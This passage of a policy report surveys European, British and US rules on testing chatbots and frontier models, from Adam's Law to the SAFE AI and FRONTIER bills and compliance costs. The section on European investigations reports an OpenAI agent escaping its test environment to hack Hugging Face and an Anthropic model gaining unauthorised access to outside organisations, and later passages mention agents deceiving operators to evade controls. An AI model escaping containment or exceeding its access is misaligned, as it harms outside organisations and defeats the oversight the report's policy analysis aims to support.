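If the maker of Juniper, the invented companion chatbot, builds it on another company's model, that company has to test the model for systemic risks. But Article 55 does not require Juniper's maker to test how the finished product treats a lonely 15-year-old. A small model trained with less computing power might be exempt even from the systemic-risk testing, although it could give equally bad advice in a crisis.

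Other European rules fill some of the gaps. The AI Act bans systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit a person's age, in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban could cover an extreme companion chatbot, but it doesn't prescribe a test. The Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to assess their risks. The Commission used it in January 2026 to investigate Grok's sexualised images because Grok was part of the social network X. The Act may not cover a chatbot with its own app.

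### The first European investigations

The first use of the new powers concerns models that broke into computer systems, not chatbots that gave bad answers. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* reported on 14 October 2026 that the AI Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

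According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, both companies had already voluntarily disclosed documents, which the office found insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. So the incidents may lead the office to examine the companies' testing more generally.

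Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the European Commission was still studying the companies' answers. An investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law.

Lawyers disagree on whether the Act applies to these incidents. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some argue the Act's research exemption excludes them. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

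The companies could argue that a laboratory test that goes wrong is still a laboratory test, since nobody meant the model to reach a real company. The Commission could answer that Hugging Face's systems are part of the real world whatever the testers intended. It could add that Article 55 would protect the public poorly if it did not cover dangers that appear before release. On the wording alone, the companies have a serious argument that the exemption covers unreleased models, but a much weaker one for models already on sale at the time of the incident.

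Punishing a company for an accident during a test may lead companies to run fewer realistic tests or disclose less about them. But excusing every accident would remove a reason to keep tests properly contained. The Commission could reduce the first problem by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for a lower fine.

The outcome will matter less for content guardrails. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice to the public is already on the market, so its maker can't rely on the exemption for earlier research. The difficulty would be showing that the harm was systemic.

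### Chatbots under British online safety law

Britain regulates chatbots through the Online Safety Act 2023, which Parliament wrote mainly for social media and search engines. It requires the services it covers to protect everyone from illegal content and children from some legal but harmful content. The Act should be fully in effect by mid-2027, according to *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026).

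Whether the Act covers a chatbot depends on its features. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a guide from the online safety regulator, explains that a chatbot is outside the law if it meets three conditions:

- Users can interact only with the chatbot, not with one another.
- It does not search several websites or databases for its answers.
- It cannot generate pornographic content.

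Juniper would probably meet all three. If its maker added web search, the law would start to apply, although the danger to a user in despair might be the same.

Ofcom's response to Grok illustrates this gap. The regulator opened an investigation into X over sexualised images that Grok had created. According to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, Ofcom decided in early February 2026 not to investigate xAI over the separate Grok app. The same technology was available on X and in the app, but X lets users share content with each other.

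Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* now lets ministers close the gap by making regulations that extend the duties on illegal content to AI services, including services based abroad that have links with the UK. Ministers must report on their progress to Parliament by 31 December 2026 unless they have put forward draft regulations by then.

A consultation on how to use the power opened on 8 December. The UK government's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) says the consultation will run until 26 January 2027, with regulations to follow later that year. The proposals also cover image, video and audio generators and tools that act for a user. Providers would have to assess how likely their service is to generate illegal material and make that less likely. Ofcom could fine those that failed to do so up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue,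 whichever is greater.

A provider that Ofcom already regulates must make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of its risks, and a new one before it significantly changes the service. In its guidance, Ofcom treats product test results as useful further evidence, but the law sets no number of test conversations and no maximum failure rate, so the assessment would still not be a robustness test. Two providers could both comply after doing very different amounts of work, and parents would have no score for comparing them.

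The new power also covers only illegal content. If Juniper encouraged a user to commit suicide, its reply could be illegal and the extended duties would apply, but a sympathetic reply that left out the crisis hotline would be legal. Ministers would need a different power to deal with such omissions, which were the most common problem in the Youth AI Safety Institute's test of ChatGPT for Teens.

### Permission to test for child abuse imagery

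In Britain, the criminal law was the main obstacle to testing whether a model would produce sexual images of children, because testers might have to break the law to do it. In a memorandum on the bill, the UK government wrote that developers could not identify when their safeguards failed or verify that a fix worked.

Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* let ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to specified offences. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge a fee for it and withdraw it. The sections have been in force since 29 June 2026, but they protect a tester only once ministers have made the regulations and authorised that tester.

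Besides images of children, the power covers offences involving extreme pornography and fake intimate images of adults, so an authorised tester could check whether an image generator will undress a woman in a photograph. It does not cover terrorism offences, so a tester examining a chatbot's answers about bomb-making would have to rely on other defences.

The need for such tests is growing. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds child abuse material online, identified 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025. The percentage increase given in the factsheet implies that it found 13 the year before. The Act makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make or possess an image generator adapted to produce child abuse material. The offence is aimed at people who alter models for this purpose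 and, according to the factsheet, will not criminalise ordinary AI developers, so it gives them no direct reason to test.

The UK government announced the testing plan in November 2025. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that technology companies and child safety charities could examine models before release under the plan, and that some campaigners wanted it to go further. The NSPCC, a children's charity, argued that testing should be mandatory.

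Its objection is strong, because the Act allows an authorised charity to run a test but doesn't oblige a developer to hand over an unreleased model, repair what the charity finds or publish the result. Careful companies that had avoided these tests for fear of prosecution can now seek permission to run them, but careless companies still don't have to test. Making the tests compulsory would be easier here than for most other content, because there is almost no dispute about what counts as a failure and no legitimate user needs the images.

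## State laws and federal bills in the United States

No federal law in the United States requires a company to test its chatbot's guardrails. Several states have passed separate laws for the two classes of harm. Their chatbot laws mostly protect children, and their laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, aim to prevent disasters that could kill dozens of people. The main bills in Congress also concern disasters, so neither they nor the state laws do much to protect an adult who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot.

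### From SB 243 to Adam's Law

California's first chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users in the state. These operators must disclose that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might be misled, and must maintain a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1119* (2026), the law also requires break reminders for minors and measures against sexually explicit material. It does not require operators to check whether any of these measures work.

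An earlier draft of California's SB 243, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2025, would have required operators to undergo regular audits by an independent third party and publish a summary of the results. Lawmakers removed the audit requirement before passing the bill.

The legislature also passed a much stricter bill that year, AB 1064. It would have kept children away from companion chatbots that were "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or causing several other harms. Since any current chatbot will probably give a bad answer at some point, a strict court could have read this as requiring a failure rate of zero. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, included in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent" but said he did not want to "effectively ban the use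 of the technology altogether". He promised to work on a new bill that built on SB 243.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. The bill, also called Adam's Law, is named for Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI after his death. It passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the office of Sen. Steve Padilla.

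### Who the law covers

Adam's Law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which depends on what the chatbot can do, not on how the company markets it. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, therefore expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots too. The law excludes customer service bots, certain video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants, as well as chatbots that colleges provide only for teaching or that employers provide only for staff.

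Operators must either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. For an app, the phone's operating system or the app store will usually send the operator the user's age bracket. A website will need another method, and under the state's proposed regulations it cannot rely on the age a user states.

A company that bars minors must check ages and publish its method, but it is exempt from the risk assessment and the audit. The maker of Juniper, the hypothetical companion chatbot, might well choose to exclude children rather than pay for an audit. That would protect children if the age check worked, but it would not benefit Juniper's adult users.

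The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of the new duties begin on 1 July.

### Whether Adam's Law requires a test

Under the statute reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator must carry out and document a risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot that children may use. The assessment must cover physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. It must summarise the results of "any evaluation of each covered harm" and describe the operator's methods, including any public benchmarks and outside experts consulted. An operator that relied only on public benchmarks must justify doing no other evaluations. All operators must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks they found.

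These provisions do not mention red-teaming, a minimum number of test conversations or a maximum failure rate. The better reading is that an operator must evaluate each harm somehow, because it has to describe its methodology for doing so. The words "any evaluation" might instead mean that it only has to report whatever evaluations it has done. In either case, the operator designs the evaluation and decides when the result is good enough. The audits don't appear to change this, because according to the official summary of the law, the auditor reports on whether the operator has established and followed policies to comply.

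The only test the statute explicitly requires is of the interface. By 1 January 2028, and every two years after that, operators must test their safety features with representative samples of children and parents to make sure people can find and use them. The statute has no similar requirement to test the guardrail against self-harm advice.

Juniper's maker could comply despite the chatbot's 2% failure rate by recording the figure and making reasonable changes before release. It could also comply if it had tested only short conversations and found a rate of 0.5%, as long as it described its method. Parents might never learn either figure, because the child safety policy that the operator must publish needs only a "high-level description" of its protections.

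Adam's Law sets stricter requirements for the chatbot's behaviour. An operator must take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of output to children, such as encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, expressing romantic interest, and claiming to be conscious. This resembles a duty of care applied to a list of specific outputs. Public prosecutors can enforce the law, and a child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, as can a parent on the child's behalf. A company accused of failing to take reasonable measures would want good test records, so the threat of a lawsuit may encourage more testing than the risk assessment does.

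The law also prescribes some design choices. By default, a child can use the chatbot for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, with notifications and memory of earlier conversations turned off. Only a parent can change these settings. For users aged 16 and 17, the company may leave memory on if it has effective controls to keep its safety measures from degrading, such as limits on long conversations. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, California has regulated technology where results are hard to measure. An inspector can easily check a one-hour limit, but a guardrail could still weaken within that hour.

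When an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either alert a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. OpenAI could therefore meet this requirement without making its parental alerts more reliable. The protocol must also provide a clear referral to a crisis service. This addresses the most common failure in the Youth AI Safety Institute's test of ChatGPT for Teens, but the statute sets no limit on how often the referral may fail to appear.

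### What the legislature removed

Earlier drafts of Adam's Law contained stronger provisions that were later removed, according to official summaries of successive versions published by CalMatters (2026), a California news organisation that tracks the state's bills. One draft would have imposed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk of harm to minors. The auditor would have had to send each report to the attorney general within 90 days, and from 2028 the attorney general would have published an annual report on the audits.

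Under the final law, the attorney general can request an audit report only "for cause" and must keep it confidential. Padilla's office, however, announced that the audits would come "with findings submitted to the California Attorney General". The for-cause requirement means the attorney general needs a reason for suspicion before seeing the report, even though the report is the most likely source of one. Confidentiality may make companies more open with their auditors, but it also prevents parents and researchers from using the reports to compare chatbots.

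California adopted separate laws on AI audits in the same month. The governor's office called them the nation's first standards for independent third-party audits and assessments of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Common standards could make it harder for a company to seek out a lenient auditor.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The state laws on frontier models rely on companies' own safety frameworks. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose the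 extent to which outside evaluators took part. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the office of the law's sponsor, Sen. Scott Wiener, adds that companies must report the most critical safety incidents and that the law protects whistleblowers. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban. Neither state now requires a particular test or sets a pass mark.

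*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports signs of a consensus on having developers publish and implement safety frameworks. This approach lets a regulator punish a company for ignoring its own framework, even if the regulator doesn't know how to test a model. But the company still writes the framework and can make it easier to follow by keeping it vague.

Both laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, covering only single incidents in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. If 60 people died after a chatbot gave them fatal advice in separate conversations, their deaths would not meet this definition.

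### The first federal drafts

In September 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed S. 2938, which would require developers to put advanced AI systems through a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The department would then use the results to recommend standards, certification and perhaps licensing, according to the bill's text on Congress.wiki. Testing before setting standards makes sense while testers are still learning what to measure, but companies would have to take the tests before anyone had decided what counted as passing. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026.

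On 4 June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Like SB 53, it would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million a day.

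The draft adds outside checking to the Californian approach. Cybersecurity Dive reports that large developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to audit them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would license these organizations. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says the centre's budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year. Licensing would screen out incompetent auditors, but licensed auditors would still have a reason to please a developer if it can choose among them.

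On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as a bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill would also let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. *Congress moves at tech pace* described the seven weeks between draft and bill as fast for Congress. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, welcomed the bill.

*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) excludes information that is already public in a substantially similar form from its definition of catastrophic risk. A chatbot that repeated a dangerous passage from a textbook could therefore fail an ordinary refusal test without creating a catastrophic risk under the bill. An evaluator would have to judge how much the model adds to what an attacker could find elsewhere, which takes more skill than counting refusals.

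Committees approved eleven AI bills during the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Stalled talks in the Senate

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, proposed that developers give the government access to new models 45 days before release. Opponents blocked his bill on 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed the White House accord. Officials who found a problem in those 45 days could warn the company, but access alone would not let them stop the release.

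Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz, both Republicans, had been negotiating a separate proposal with Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report on the talks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. Developers would also have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.

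The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models, while Cruz later spoke of a role for "independent judges". *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said the committee could not take up the bill until after the November election because the two sides had not agreed on it.

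Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the negotiations and published her own framework on 7 October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes her plan for NIST, the federal standards agency, to write safety standards for frontier models. The government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that companies met the standards.

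Cantwell's plan would divide the testing by subject. A committee aide suggested that government experts could test whether AI helps with biological or nuclear weapons, while outside testers could examine whether AI agents deceive their operators. This division is sensible because some weapons tests require classified knowledge. The plan has no legislative text and leaves the penalties for later discussion. Cantwell's position has changed considerably since earlier in the year, when she co-sponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards.

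### Three bills in December

Three more ambitious proposals were before Congress by early December. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, then a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor.

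Hashim and colleagues compared the three proposals. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table lists them alongside the July version of FRONTIER and the Senate talks.

| Proposal | Who tests or checks | Who can stop a model | Which harms count | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Senate talks** (September) | Not agreed | The government, subject to court review | Catastrophic risks | Overridden |
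| **FRONTIER** (July) | Independent auditors | The government can suspend it | Catastrophic risks | New state laws on frontier audits, incident reports and risk disclosure give way |
| **FRONTIER** (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government can block it | Dangers from advanced models | Stronger laws survive |
| **MONITOR** | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | Dangers from advanced models | Stronger laws survive |
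| **SAFE AI** | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary can block it | Dangers from advanced models | Stronger laws survive |

SAFE AI is the only one of the three December texts that combines government testers with mandatory government safety standards, which makes it the closest to an outcome standard. The evaluators would test a model both before the company used it internally and before release. This could catch incidents like those in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight.

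FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards. Officials who wanted to block a model would have no agreed standard to cite, which could make their decision slower and easier to contest. But Congress would not have to set a standard before anyone knows how to measure whether a model meets it.

A staff shortage at the regulator would affect MONITOR's approval requirement and the other bills' blocking powers very differently. Suppose the regulator can properly review ten models a year and companies want to release fifteen. Under an approval requirement, five models would have to wait, even if they were safe. Under a blocking power, companies could release a model unless officials objected, so five would reach the public without a proper review. A legislator who worries mostly about catastrophic misuse might accept the wait, but it would be hard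 to justify for a chatbot whose main danger is that it fails to give users a crisis hotline number.

Government testing also depends on staff and money. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a blueprint OpenAI published in June and warned that a testing requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the capacity to carry it out. But it noted that there are only about five frontier developers, so government assessments could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch. Government testers who are independent of the companies can still face pressure from politicians. Using both government and private testers would cost more but make it harder for one side to suppress a bad result.

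Most of SAFE AI's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would have emergency powers almost immediately. None of the three bills has become law, and any that fails to pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress, which improves the prospects of Cantwell's and Schiff's ideas, but President Trump could still veto a bill.

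### Who wants a mandate

The strongest call for a federal mandate came from outside Congress. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for mandatory independent audits and for binding safety standards set by the government, "not AI companies". Both demands address weaknesses in the voluntary commitments.

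Three days earlier, Schiff (2026) had made a related argument in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. Schiff welcomed the suggestion of placing independent monitors inside AI companies but wanted a law requiring every company to accept them. In her statement on the SAFE AI outline, Jacobs said that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, more mildly, wanted companies to show they had "done their homework" before their systems went into wide use.

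Some executives agree, at least about frontier models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one, but opposed a general pause. His plan is much closer to SAFE AI than to the accord he had signed in September. It also goes well beyond his 2025 request that Congress make developers disclose their testing methods and plans for reducing risk.

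In its June blueprint, OpenAI proposes that Congress adopt the main duties in the state laws and then override those laws. The White House and some Republicans in Congress still prefer voluntary standards. So there is more agreement that frontier models should be tested than on whether the law should require it, and that agreement rarely extends to everyday chatbot content.

### Whether state laws would survive

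Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, has divided people who otherwise agree on testing. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Amodei had called such a ban "too blunt". In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal them by executive order.

The Great American AI Act draft proposed a narrower version. For three years, states would be unable to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but they could still regulate how people use or deploy them. The sponsors said the bill would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois measure, SB 315. State attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the new federal standards.

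The case for preemption is that developers release the same model in every state. If New York required one test and California another, a developer might have to do both without making anyone safer, and the strictest state would in effect set the rule for the whole country. Cruz wants a federal standard to deal with this "burgeoning patchwork". The argument is strong for frontier models, where a few companies each release a few models a year. But it is weaker while the state laws are so similar, since a company can use much the same framework in both states.

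Opponents of preemption fear that Congress will pass a weak standard and then not revise it. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current minimum for state laws into a maximum. The September coalition also asked Congress to set a minimum that states could exceed. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written.

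The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the federal draft's definition of catastrophic risk was broader than the state laws' in one respect, because it did not require the deaths or damage to come from a single incident. But the draft's definition of a reportable safety incident left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. Replacing the state laws would therefore have strengthened some protections and weakened others.

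The draft would probably have left state chatbot laws in force. DLA Piper's *US Federal*, a law firm's analysis, concluded that the draft would not affect rules on companion bots. Adam's Law regulates chatbots that operators make available to the public, so it appears to regulate deployment rather than development. But if the only way to fix a guardrail is to retrain the model, a company that builds its own model might argue that the state is regulating development. Congress could prevent that dispute by explicitly exempting child safety laws.

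By December there were three new bills, and none would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called a remarkable shift. Jacobs described SAFE AI as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wanted to leave Utah and other states room for their own safeguards. A future compromise could still bring back preemption, because it is one of the few things supporters of testing can offer Cruz.

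### Adults between the two kinds of law

Under the two California statutes and SB 53, what a company must assess before release depends on who could be harmed and how badly:

| What the chatbot does | Main law | Assessment before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages a 15-year-old to self-harm | Adam's Law | Yes, from July 2027 |
| Encourages a 30-year-old to self-harm | SB 243 | No, but the operator needs a protocol |
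| Writes false stories about an election | None of the three | No |
| Helps an attacker build a biological weapon | SB 53 | Yes, if a large developer made the model |

After Adam's Law, SB 243 still protects adults by requiring operators to disclose that a chatbot is not human and to have and publish a suicide protocol. New York's AI companion law has similar protections for users of all ages. Faegre Drinker (2025) noted that New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, while Californians may be able to sue operators themselves. Both laws focus on suicide and self-harm. An adult whose chatbot reinforces a delusion or gives dangerous advice about medicines will usually have to rely on general consumer or liability law, as the states suing OpenAI are doing. New Jersey's A5607 would make such claims easier but would not require testing.

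The federal proposals follow the same division. Schiff sponsored the MONITOR Act for frontier models and, with Republican John Curtis, a separate bill to protect children. *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026) describes the second bill's mandatory design guardrails and parental settings for chatbots. The September coalition letter also mentions child chatbot safety, but only among other important measures outside its minimum demands. Cantwell's framework covers both frontier models and children's use of AI, as well as AI in "consequential decisions".

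Even SAFE AI's liability rule may not help most adult users. Hashim and colleagues describe it as covering unintended actions that models take against third parties. That description fits an AI agent that hacks a company, but it fits poorly when a chatbot gives its user bad advice.

There are reasons for the gap. Almost everyone agrees that children need protection, and a disaster that kills thousands would affect people who never chose to use AI. Adults can decide for themselves what to read, and a law that limits what a chatbot may tell them raises harder questions about free speech. But adults in a crisis cannot always look after themselves, and six of the seven people in the California suits filed in late 2025 were adults.

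A state could extend the risk assessment in Adam's Law to adults without the time limits and parental controls, which would make no sense for a 30-year-old. The assessment would require the company to find out how its chatbot responds to adults in despair, and to take reasonable steps if the answers are bad, but it would not forbid any answer.

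## Costs, competition and open-weight models

Requiring tests for more chatbots would also increase the total cost of testing. Critics of a mandate argue that small companies would suffer most. Testing takes money and time, and much of the cost is the same whatever the company's size. A law meant to restrain the largest AI companies could therefore protect them from competition.

Suppose a law required a $1 million audit every year. That would be 20% of revenue for an app maker that takes in $5 million a year, but 0.02% for a company that takes in $5 billion. The small company might close, and its customers might move to the large one.

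Robustness tests are largely a fixed cost. The number of test conversations a company needs depends on how rare the failures are, not on how many people use the chatbot. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 test conversations without a failure, whether the chatbot is ChatGPT or an app with 10,000 users. Large companies have more products, languages and versions to test, but their costs won't rise in proportion to their number of users.

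### What the estimates say

Most published estimates are for other AI or privacy rules, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of mandatory robustness testing. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats estimates that put the cost of the EU's AI Act at up to €400,000 for some systems, or up to 17% of development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats the same figures and traces the 17% to a 2021 study, which came out before the Act had a duty to red-team the most capable models. Both figures are upper limits, and a company that already tests its chatbot would have lower added costs than one that does no testing.

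California's official estimate for a different duty, a privacy risk assessment, is far lower. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that the state's economists assumed 120 hours of work in the first year, or $6,768 per business. Rinehart calculated that hiring outside consultants would raise this to $17,760. He also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer, and two estimated 400 to 580 hours. This is weak evidence because the chatbots had no records from real companies, but official estimates can also be badly wrong.

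The gap between cost estimates was wider for a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed for advanced models. The government's figures worked out to 333 hours a year for each company. Even at the $100.61 an hour that California assumed for lawyers, that is about $33,500. One technology executive put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500, roughly 20 times as much.

By a rough calculation, the cost of a self-harm test falls between these extremes. If a clinician spends ten minutes on each of 3,000 test conversations and charges $150 an hour, the reading costs $75,000, or 1.5% of $5 million in revenue. Reading 300 conversations would cost $7,500. Designing the test and fixing the chatbot would add to these costs, but a useful test could still cost less than $1 million.

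O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, separate administrative costs, such as paperwork, from the cost of changing a product to meet a standard. A mandate is meant to bring about the second kind of spending. If Juniper's maker spends $200,000 on fixing its answers to people in crisis, the law has worked. Spending the same amount on describing the old answers to an auditor would not help those people.

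There is better evidence on who bears such costs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies of the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, which applies to companies of all sizes. One study found that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1%. Another found that firms stored 26% less data, but that their production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%. According to the review, the most reliable finding is that small firms bore the cost and large ones gained from the resulting concentration. So the critics are probably right about the direction of the effect, though the effect of a narrower law might be smaller.

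### Sparing small firms without exempting dangerous ones

The simplest remedy is a size threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that legislators often use thresholds to exempt some companies from burdensome duties, and that these thresholds must be measurable. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A $1 million audit would cost such a company less than 0.2% of its revenue, so the objection about small firms is weak against a law like this.

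Revenue is a poor guide to the danger of a companion chatbot, however. Character.AI's revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, or about $64 million a year, so a $500 million threshold would have exempted it. A small companion app may attract lonely or distressed users and have no staff who know how to help them.

The invented figures below show why a legislator might still start with the largest companies:

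| | Small companion app | Large general chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **Weekly users** | 100,000 | 1 billion |
| **Users in a risky conversation** | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 |
| **Failure rate** | 20% | 2% |
| **Bad answers a week** | 400 | 20,000 |
| **Audit cost per bad answer prevented** | $96 | $2 |

The last row assumes that a $1 million audit halves the failure rate for a year. The small app is 200 times as dangerous for each user, but the large chatbot gives 50 times as many bad answers in total. If a $75,000 test also halved the small app's failure rate for a year, each bad answer prevented would cost about $7. A cheap test for small apps therefore makes more sense than a full audit or an exemption.

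A public body could lower the price further by writing one set of test conversations for everyone and keeping part of it secret, so that companies couldn't train their chatbots on that part. The law could also match the requirements to the risk by requiring a short test for every companion app and an outside audit only for those that failed it or had many young users.

O'Keefe and Frazier, who generally disagree about how much to regulate AI, propose that legislatures pass laws now that take effect only once AI has made compliance cheap enough. They expect AI systems to take over much of the work of compliance, including running evaluations and compiling reports. This approach would help small firms most, but the law wouldn't protect the public until it took effect, and someone would have to decide when the condition was met. Automation also suits some tests better than others. Software can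 run thousands of test conversations about self-harm overnight, although people must check its grading. A laboratory trial of whether a model helps with biology still takes as long as the experiments do.

### Rules that keep rivals out

Regulatory capture means a law or regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. A large company can support strict rules that its rivals can't afford, or weaken the rules that apply to itself. Size thresholds and cheap tests help prevent rules from shutting out rivals, but they don't stop companies from weakening them.

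David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan for outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies "regulatory capture" and accused him of trying to keep rivals out. Sacks argued that big labs could absorb the fixed costs but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models used in business (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

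Amodei had answered a similar charge in August, saying that Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that slowed the leading companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or applied only to the most advanced models.

Such exemptions answer the charge for start-ups, but not for a rival just large enough to fall under the law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators. A law that required them everywhere would therefore cost Anthropic little and could cost its closest rivals more. But a company that sincerely wanted to be careful, and feared that less careful rivals would undercut it, would ask for the same law. Amodei's support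 for a mandate is consistent with either motive, so it is more useful to look at whom the law would cover.

Sacks's point about custom models also depends on what the law covers. It would be absurd to make a hospital hire embedded evaluators because it had adapted an existing model to summarise patient notes. The European Commission's guidelines largely avoid this problem, because a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on the maker's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

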